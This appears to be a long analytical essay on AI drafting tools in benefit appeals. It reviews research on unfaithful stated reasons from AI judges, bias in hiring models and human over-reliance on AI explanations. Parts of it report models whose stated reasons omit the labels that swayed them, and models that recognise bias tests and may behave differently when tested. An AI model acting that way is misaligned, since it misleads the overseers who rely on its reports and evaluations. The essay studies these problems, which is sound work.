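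Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the wording of the models' reasons changed when the labels changed but the verdict did not. The scores were 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical. They are hard to interpret, because two texts with nothing in common would score only about 0.5 on the same formula. The study did not count how often the models' reasons mentioned the labels' influence.

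*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI judges' stated reasons mentioned invented labels attached to the texts they compared. The study gave six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, labelled by author or date, then swapped the labels within each pair. When one story was dated 2025 and the other 1950, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points towards the story dated 2025, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers moved by 30 points, and its reasons didn't mention the labels either.

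On average across all models and labels, the models mentioned the label in about 10 per cent of their reasons for factual answers and 2 per cent for stories. These percentages include cases where the label made no difference, so they aren't comparable with the disclosure rates from hint tests, though a rate of zero is bad on either measure.

Some models also gave reasons that mentioned a factor with little or no effect on their choices. On factual questions, 46 per cent of the reasons from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 25 per cent of those from Google's Gemma-3-27B mentioned whether the author was Black or white. Swapping those labels moved Qwen's choices by 3 points and Gemma's not at all. Someone who relied on the reasons would have suspected these two models of racial bias and missed the effect of dates on Claude 3 Haiku's choices.

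In both experiments, the basic prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second. Tapwal and colleagues also tried the opposite order. The model first wrote notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages it relied on. It then had to score the summaries and reach a verdict from these notes alone, without editing them. The models called between 82 and 94 per cent of the pairs ties, whatever the labels. Only telling the models to consider the same four criteria did not stop the labels from changing their verdicts. They called 71 to 84 per cent of pairs ties without labels, but 8 to 22 per cent with the first set of labels.

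Dunn's agency could copy this by making the model quote the evidence for each finding before it recommends a result. It should expect a smaller benefit, though, because most of the improvement came from declaring ties, and an appeal can't end in a tie.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) reports that AI judges change their verdicts when someone tells them what is true, even when they inspect the evidence. It found that telling a judge what is true had far more effect than asking it to check the same point, and that the effect was largest when the claim was attributed to an expert. On four of five datasets, a false claim of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than a false claim of success did. The original refusal in Dunn's file is a claim of this kind.

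### True reasons that do not help

A stated reason can be true and a real ground of the decision, yet still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family who apply for US public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of their own, either of which disqualifies them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only that their assets were too high. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

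Suppose that Dunn's state also requires claimants to register with its job service, and she hasn't. Her letter mentions only the undated message.

| Change to Dunn's file | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| The phone company dates the message to three weeks before she resigned | Refused |
| She registers with the job service | Refused |
| Both | Paid |

An explanation passes Arunkumar's test if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the refusal. Let D be the decision rule, x Dunn's file, and C the facts the explanation cites, excluding whatever she is asking for. The explanation passes if some file y differs from x only in C and D(y) = paid. Dunn's letter fails the test even though everything in it is true.

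An explanation therefore has to cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. One fact can be enough if the reasons share it. Dunn had to warn her employer and give them a chance to fix the problem, and a date three weeks before she resigned could satisfy both requirements. If those were the only obstacles, a letter that cited just the missing date would be sufficient.

An appeal about past events differs from a housing application because Dunn can only prove when she sent the message, not change it. If she sent it after resigning, no explanation can give her recourse on that ground, and the kindest letter would make this clear. Arunkumar did not measure whether models tell people when no change they could make would help.

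Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models then explained the programs' refusals. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the result. Where a refusal had several reasons, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23 to 70 per cent of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 per cent.

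Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true does not catch the explanations that fail when the person acts on them. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37 per cent would still have left the person refused. Three AI judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and those ratings hardly distinguished the explanations that passed from those that failed. When GPT-6 Luna rated whether acting on the explanation would work, it ranked a passing explanation above a failing one about 97 per cent of the time.

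The test is lenient, since an explanation can pass without recommending a change that would reverse the refusal. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the refused person exactly what to change, then made those changes. They reversed the refusal only 17 to 21 per cent of the time.

Giving the model the program's complete list of reasons worked best, bringing the same three models to an average of 95 per cent. Asking for every rule behind the refusal also helped, by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had most room to improve. According to official commentary on US credit rules, listing more than four reasons in a letter is unlikely to help an applicant. But a lender that follows this advice could leave out the reason that leads to the applicant's next refusal.

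A program can check whether Dunn has registered with the job service, but not whether she or her supervisor is telling the truth. To decide that, the agency would have to rerun the drafting model with the date added, which would also test whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

### Race, gender and origin

Some grounds would never appear in a lawful decision letter, and the person being judged could not change them. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play US immigration officers and choose between two invented applicants 10,000 times. Both models favoured women, even though GPT-3.5 said in a separate interview that gender "should not influence immigration decisions".

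Mao and Zhao's estimates imply that, given a man and a woman with the same profile, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman about 58 per cent of the time and GPT-4 about 63 per cent. For people in the original experiment, the figure is about 53 per cent. Mao and Zhao call the preference for women slight, which describes the people's preference better than the models', although gender affected either model's choices far less than a job offer did.

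For nationality, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. GPT-4 suggested in its interview that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, but the estimates imply that it would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian applicant about 59 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a model's general account of its principles is a poor guide to its decisions. Because the choices were one-word answers without reasons, it did not test whether the model gives false reasons for particular decisions.

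Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined the reasoning behind particular decisions. They gave models real résumés, varied the names to suggest different races and genders, and told the models not to be biased. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompt also described a real company's culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

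In one such setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the implied race or gender changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning text. Any one of those changes could have been due to chance, but the overall gap of 10 to 11 points is hard to explain that way.

A name can suggest class or age as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside several open models. They measured the average difference in the models' internal activity between inputs about Black and white people, then shifted the activity to the midpoint. They did the same for gender. The bias fell below 2.5 points in every setting. It also fell when the résumé's only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race and using it.

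Two larger experiments from 2026 make it harder to say whether current models are biased and, if so, in which direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results were borderline.

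Results from one old model are weak evidence of a trend across model generations. The task also seems to matter, since GPT-3.5 favoured men in this experiment but women in Mao and Zhao's. Gao and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, so there were no stated reasons to compare with the decisions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Listing a candidate first had about twice the effect of the largest racial difference in the same rankings, although the gap between those two effects could be due to chance.

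Vohra and Ravikiran's result is consistent with that of Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal and turned off the models' reasoning where they could. An agency that adds a template, a policy manual and a target for the number of refusals is using a different system from the one they tested.

### Extracted rationales in human rights cases

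An engineer can use software to pick out the parts of a case file that most affected a model's output, instead of asking the model for its reasons. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tried this on European Court of Human Rights cases in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the court had found a violation. They then used two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, to select fragments of each case as the rationale for the prediction.

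Namazov and colleagues scored the fragments on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Fragments are sufficient if the model's confidence stays about the same when it is given only those fragments, and comprehensive if its confidence drops when they are removed from the file. MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random fragments. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, clearly better than random only on comprehensiveness.

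A legal expert then read the ISR and MaRC fragments from ten cases. The expert found that the fragments neither supported a finding of violation nor were enough to reach one in nine of the ten cases for ISR and seven for MaRC. Many were scraps such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13". A second lawyer had picked out whole paragraphs by hand, preserving the order of events. These paragraphs were far more sufficient, although shorter in total than MaRC's fragments.

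One expert and ten cases can't support a general conclusion, and the extraction methods may have broken up sensible passages. But if LEGAL-BERT was relying on dates and paragraph numbers, the unreadable rationale was accurate, and a fluent paragraph about the right to a fair trial would have hidden the problem. An auditor who saw the fragments would have good reason to stop the agency from using the tool.

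### Testing many altered cases

A pattern like GPT-3.5's preference for white-sounding names cannot appear in a single letter. Gao and colleagues found that, out of 24,024 pairs, the model advanced only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 and only the other applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the remaining 94 per cent of pairs, the name made no difference.

An agency would need many files to find a bias of this size. With 500 pairs, it should expect the two decisions to differ in about 29, split roughly 20 to 9. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 per cent of the time, so a cautious statistician would not report a bias.

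The average gap can also understate how often a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent, but the overall gap was only 3 points because many of the differences cancelled out. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name is still harmed, even if another applicant gains one because of theirs. The agency should report both figures, and rerun some unaltered files to see how often the model changes its answer when the file stays the same.

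Mistakes in a study's design can make bias appear where there is none. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the wording of the instructions changed. But the two groups had received different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared equivalent applications.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. In that experiment, the models always ranked four applications equal when only the names differed, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. They also ranked the applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties might just reflect the identical text. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of varying quality, the models described the request as a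 test of bias or fairness only 2 per cent of the time. An agency should therefore hide its altered files among ordinary ones.

Even a well-designed test would miss some faults. If the model treats every undated message as worthless, changing the claimant's name, sex or nationality will not reveal the error, because the model makes it for every claimant. Someone who knows the law has to read the drafts to notice it.

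Other traits are hard to change in isolation. To turn Dunn into an office worker, an engineer would have to change her job title, her shifts, her supervisor's testimony and perhaps the way she speaks, because changing only the title would describe an office worker who picks orders at night. Any of these changes might affect the result on its own.

The tests also cover only the draft. If the model treats warehouse and office staff alike but the referee finds office staff more believable, the agency will discover this only by comparing the decisions referees sign.

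## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

Rerunning altered files can expose faults in a drafting tool, but it doesn't help with the draft the referee is reviewing today. If that draft wrongly refuses Ruth Dunn her benefit, the referee is the last person who can stop it before the letter goes out. An explanation seems bound to help, since a referee who can see the reasoning can also see where it fails.

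Most experiments have not supported this, and their results are easy to misread because an explanation can affect three things. It can affect the referee's accuracy, or how often the signed decision is right. It can also raise the referee's trust in the tool, whether or not that trust is warranted. Finally, it can affect Dunn's ability to contest the refusal, which depends on what she receives, not on what the referee saw.

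### A hundred drafts, ten of them wrong

Suppose the tool writes 100 drafts and 10 of them are wrong. Each draft recommends either paying or refusing, so a referee who rejects a draft reaches the right result only if the draft was wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that is easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught, out of 10 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
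| Correct drafts rejected, out of 90 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| Drafts signed | 76 | 93 | 83 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 89 | 89 |

With the persuasive explanation, referees catch three of the ten wrong drafts instead of six, so over-reliance, the share of wrong drafts they accept, rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Their correct decisions still rise from 78 to 89, because they agree with the tool more often and so overrule fewer correct drafts. A referee who approved all 100 drafts without reading them would do slightly better, with 90 correct decisions.

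Both explanations lead to 89 correct decisions, but two wrong drafts get through with the one that is easy to check, compared with seven with the other. An agency that measured only accuracy would see no difference between them, and one that measured agreement would choose the explanation that lets more wrong drafts through.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations, makes the same distinction by treating a reviewer as a detector with two separate properties. One is the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and the other is the threshold for accepting them. Psychologists often measure the ability with a quantity called d′:

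d′ = z(share of wrong drafts rejected) − z(share of correct drafts rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. In the table, d′ is 1.1 without an explanation, 1.2 with the persuasive one and 2.1 with the one that is easy to check. The persuasive explanation has therefore hardly improved the referees' ability to spot a mistake, and has mainly made them more willing to sign. *Beyond Accuracy* found that showing an AI reviewer a record of how a system reached its recommendation moved the reviewer's threshold, even when the quality of the answers stayed the same.

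### Beer reviews and law school questions

Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, including an explanation that taught them nothing.

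They therefore recruited 1,626 people online for tasks on which the AI was about as good as they were. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that influenced the recommendation.

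On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 per cent of the time. In all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence figure alone.

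These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT explanations resemble what a language model can now write for Dunn's referee. The reasoning for each correct answer came from a test-preparation book, and the researchers wrote an equally concise and logical argument for every wrong one.

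On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few. People seem to have used explanations more to save effort than to check the AI. In a sample of written answers, 29 people said they used the highlighting to skim a review, while 17, about 5 per cent of those who had explanations, said they used it to test the AI's reasoning.

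People spent about 17 seconds on a beer review and were paid a few cents for it, so they had less at stake than a referee. But a referee with ten minutes and a long transcript also looks for ways to save effort, and relying on a fluent draft is one of them.

### When checking costs less than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who skip the explanation may be choosing sensibly. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, it saves no work, so people either do the task themselves or trust the AI. They should use an explanation only when it lets them check the AI's answer with much less effort.

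They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across.

The highlighted route did not change over-reliance in the small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in the large mazes, which were hard to solve alone. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, although both contained the same information. In another experiment, the researchers paid more for correct answers, and over-reliance fell.

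This result is the best reason to think that explanations can work, but the mazes made wrong suggestions easy to catch, because every one came with an explanation that visibly broke the rules. If a language model misjudges Dunn, the error in its explanation will not be so visible. The explanation may be entirely consistent and still rest on one misread answer on page 31 of the transcript.

Some findings also take longer to check than others. A referee can check "The resignation letter does not mention childcare" in ten seconds. To check "Dunn never raised the problem before she left", the referee has to read the whole file, because no quotation can prove that something is absent, and two passages of her testimony are inaudible. Many refusals rest on findings of this second kind, which explanations do the least to help a referee check.

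Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance by paying people for being right. This counts against Nevada's plan to investigate referees' disagreements with the draft, which would make finding a mistake more trouble for referees, however good the explanation.

### What the averages hide

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

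People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either comparison.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

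If that is right, human review will become harder to justify by its average accuracy as drafting tools improve. It might still be worth keeping to catch rare, serious mistakes, which barely affect the average. An agency that keeps referees for this reason should measure how many of these mistakes they catch.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated its earlier work to cover generative AI, including language models. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people again did better with AI than without it (0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35).

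This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). Language models may write more useful explanations than the older systems did. The gain could also be the effect in the middle column of the invented table, because an explanation that only increases agreement will raise people's scores whenever the AI is better than they are, as it usually was in the decision tasks that tested the AI alone. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in some other way. Vaccaro and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

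People may need feedback to benefit from explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 review and found that in the few that told people whether they had been right, the human–AI combination tended to outperform either alone, especially when the AI also explained itself. But feedback isn't sufficient, since Bansal's participants got it after every item and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. Dunn's referee gets almost no feedback, because referees learn that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals and wins, and perhaps not even then.

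### Explanations written by language models

The most encouraging recent result comes from another LSAT experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The AI recommended the right answer to 60 per cent of the questions. People saw its answer alone, with probabilities, or with an explanation by an expert or a language model.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
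|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | at least 87.5% | under 50%, but the highest | 72.5% |

The 87.5 per cent follows from the other figures. Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the figure in the first column of percentages plus 0.4 times the figure in the second. If overall accuracy is 72.5 per cent and the second figure is below 50, the first must be above 87.5.

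Unlike Bansal's explanations, the language model's therefore helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They were also the only form of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60 per cent. But at least 15 of the 24 points gained over showing the answer alone came from people accepting more correct recommendations. People still got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong, and they rated these explanations highest for trust. An agency that saw a 24-point gain might reasonably worry less about errors, even though most of the wrong drafts could still get through.

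An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against a short passage. But Dunn's appeal depends on whether she told her supervisor something in a conversation that nobody recorded.

There is less evidence from professional evaluators, and it is less favourable to explanations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 submissions to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate. Accuracy meant agreement with four human experts, who could be wrong about which inventions had promise.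 However, the task resembles adjudication more closely than a maze does.

Judges may be harder to persuade. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, finds that these tools have had little or no effect on judges' decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. This evidence may not apply to draft decisions, because the tools supply only a prediction and the judge must still decide what to do about it. A judge who agrees with a draft that already contains findings, a result and a place to sign has much less work to do.

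The Nuffield Foundation's review found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases they sorted, advised on or decided. Evaluations there asked staff how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output. Staff could answer both questions favourably even if the tool was making them miss mistakes.

Having a second language model screen the drafts is a poor way for an agency to avoid the problem if that model is weak. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. In one set, 23.2 per cent of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, judged 57.8 per cent to be correct. It accepted even more when it could also see the reasoning behind the answers.

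When some weak models judged answers to a set of simple maths problems, they accepted nearly all of them once they could see the reasoning. This made the models look like better judges, because about 94 per cent of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning also made them accept more answers in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The researchers think a chain of reasoning can stay consistent after an early mistake, so each later step looks sound to the judge. An agency testing a screening model or a referee should therefore use a sample with plenty of wrong drafts.

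### Fewer appeals

Unlike the referee, Dunn has to decide whether to appeal, rather than whether to trust the tool. In the November 2026 study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, in which people imagined losing in court, explanations made them less inclined to appeal. Participants' emotional trust in the process also rose, from 2.72 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, according to UCD Smurfit School.

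The explanations made people less hostile but did not leave them content. Their emotional trust was still below the middle of the scale, and their intention to appeal was above it. The groups differed in which explanation they read, not in whether the ruling was right, so the result cannot show whether explanations discouraged appeals against correct rulings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and that an appeal succeeds only if the refusal was wrong.

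| | Rightly refused people who appeal | Wrongly refused people who appeal | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Explanation that soothes everyone equally | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people judge their chances | 190 | 80 | 270 |

With the soothing explanation, 90 people avoid an appeal they would have lost. If each appeal takes a referee three hours, that frees 270 hours for other cases. But ten more people lose money that the law entitles them to. Whether the soothing explanation is better overall depends on how much worse it is to discourage a good appeal than to hear a bad one, and on how many refusals are wrong to begin with. If half of the refusals were wrong, the same explanation would discourage as many good appeals as bad ones.

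An explanation that helps people judge their chances cuts the total number of appeals further and still brings in 30 more of the wrongly refused. A fall in appeals could therefore come from a better letter or from a more soothing one. The share of appeals that succeed is a more useful measure, because it stays at 10 per cent with the soothing letter and rises to about 30 per cent with the informative one. Better still, the agency could reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and count the mistakes. Appeals are also one of the few sources of feedback for referees, so a letter that discourages well-founded appeals makes it harder for referees to learn when the tool is wrong.

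*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* separates two reasons to value a person's ability to contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects the person's dignity. The paper also discusses whether an explanation must be faithful to the system's behaviour or can be a plausible approximation. A plausible approximation may be useless or even harmful for correcting errors, because it can send Dunn looking for a document that would not have changed the decision. It might make her feel respected, at least until she learned that the explanation was inaccurate.

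### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, objects to rules that require a person to oversee them. Green argues that people are not good at this oversight, and that the rules do harm by making flawed systems look safe to adopt. An agency that couldn't defend letting a tool refuse benefits by itself can say that an official signs every decision, and the official gets the blame if something goes wrong. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's work as evidence that oversight often becomes procedural rather than substantive.

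An explanation can make this worse by giving the referee reasoning to agree with, which the agency can show a court. The file then looks as if two careful parties had considered the case.

Public opinion offers little protection against wrong decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 people across two experiments evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than human ones. Giving a human the final say removed this difference, even when that person barely scrutinised the recommendation. It removed the difference fully among White and conservative participants, but only partly in some other groups. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with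 264 people, also found that people rated joint human–AI decisions about as fair as human ones.

This strongly supports the part of Green's argument about legitimacy. If a few seconds of human attention make a ruling seem fair, the public won't think better of an agency that pays for more. Human review may still be useful, but people's sense of fairness doesn't show whether it works.

Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* that a single official, remote from the people affected, will miss harms that run across many cases, and that those people should question a system before it does damage. Their project with the city of Austin brought in about 409 residents over five meetings, and thirteen community organisations are now testing the method, but there are no results yet. In Dunn's case, warehouse workers might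 well have told the agency that people in their job give notice by text message, but they could not have told it whether Dunn did.

### Designs that make people check

The main reply to Green is that reviewers fail because most explanations are designed to justify a recommendation, and that different designs would help reviewers test it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand the AI and how reliable it is. Most of the successes so far have been of the first kind.

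Reasonable evidence supports giving people sources they can check. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations tend to make people rely more on a language model whether it is right or wrong, while verifiable sources reduce over-reliance when it is wrong and support reliance when it is right. People also took inconsistencies in a model's output as a sign that it might be unreliable. The finding on sources fits the maze results, because a good citation makes an answer quicker to check.

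*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes an AI assistant for courts reviewing default judgments. These are rulings against people who never responded to the claim, so no opponent is there to point out a missing document. The assistant goes through the legal requirements one at a time, gives a recommendation on whether the filings meet each one, and cites the quotation or table it relied on. Court staff and judges still decide. The design has a sound basis, but nobody has yet shown that it helps staff catch more mistakes. A referee using a similar tool in Dunn's case would see her text message beside the finding about it, and might notice that the supervisor's testimony mentions receiving "a message about the kids" that week.

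The evidence that counter-arguments help people catch wrong decisions is weaker than one would expect. In some of Bansal's experiments, the AI explained the two most likely answers instead of one, or did so only when its confidence was low. The second method made people less likely to follow the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but did not make them significantly more accurate. It is easier to doubt a recommendation than to find the right answer, so a draft that also argued for paying Dunn might stop her referee from signing too quickly but still leave them unsure whom to believe.

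Partial explanations can work better than full ones. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, apparently because people had to work out the rest. The results varied with the difficulty of the task and how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

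This is a mild form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a process so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the idea that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. They tested three ways to interrupt this habit. One example, cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is making people wait before they see the explanation. The designs reduced over-reliance, but they also made people reject more correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a tool based on what its users say they prefer.

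None of this evidence comes from officials deciding whom to believe. It supports giving referees short citations to the record and using a procedure that makes them think before they read the conclusion. One such procedure is writing a provisional note, which the earlier evidence on writing reasons also supports. The evidence does not support adding a longer or more eloquent rationale. It also does not fully resolve Green's objection, because an agency can buy a tool with excellent citations and still give its referees ten minutes per file.

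Green's objection becomes much weaker only if the agency measures which errors its referees catch. It could copy the design of *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), in which education experts reviewed identical pieces of student work, each with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system, then measured the experts' revised marks.

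The agency could mix deliberately wrong drafts, based on old appeals with a known answer, into its referees' ordinary work. Half would wrongly refuse benefit and half would wrongly pay it, and the agency would withdraw them before any letter went out. It should also count how often referees reject correct drafts, since someone who rejected everything would catch every mistake. With 200 planted drafts, a catch rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to tell two kinds of explanation apart if referees catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts with one and 80 per cent with the other, and to tell the public roughly how much protection the referee's signature provides.

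## Whether stated uncertainty is accurate

A referee with ten minutes per file could use the time better if each draft showed how likely it was to be wrong. Ruth Dunn's draft gives 80 per cent confidence that refusal is correct. The next draft, for a man who filed his appeal two months late, might give 99. The referee could sign that draft in a minute and spend the other nine replaying part of Dunn's hearing. But if drafts at 99 per cent are wrong as often as drafts at 80, relying on the figures would lead the referee to rush files that need just as much checking.

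### What the 80 per cent refers to

An evaluator can be unsure about four different things, and a single percentage hides which of them is the problem.

| What is uncertain | The question in Dunn's appeal | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Did she tell her supervisor before she resigned? | The date of her message |
| The meaning of the rule | Is an hour's warning enough? | A ruling from a higher court |
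| Which values should govern | How much worse is a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment? | A choice by the legislature, if anything |
| The evaluator's own consistency | Would the same evaluator rule the same way next week? | Asking again |

Suppose the model assigns a 60 per cent probability to Dunn having given no warning. If she did give one, it came an hour before she resigned, and the model assigns a 50 per cent probability to the statute accepting such short notice. The probability that refusal is correct is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. If Dunn saw the two uncertainties separately, she could ask the phone company for evidence of a warning and ask a lawyer whether an hour's notice is enough, but she couldn't tell from the 80 per cent total that either step might help.

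The third row is the kind of doubt that Cox says judges leave out of their reasons, and nobody can check a percentage attached to it against an outcome. The fourth row is easy to confuse with the first two. A model could refuse Dunn's appeal in 100 runs out of 100 and still be right to put its confidence at 80 per cent, because refusal is more likely to be correct in every run. Consistency alone is therefore a poor guide to how sure an evaluator should be.

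### Ten rulings scored by hand

Confidence figures need both calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, and they discriminate if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. To measure either, the agency needs to know which answers were right. Suppose experienced referees decide ten old appeals afresh, with as much time as they want, and agree with seven of the tool's drafts.

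| Draft | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
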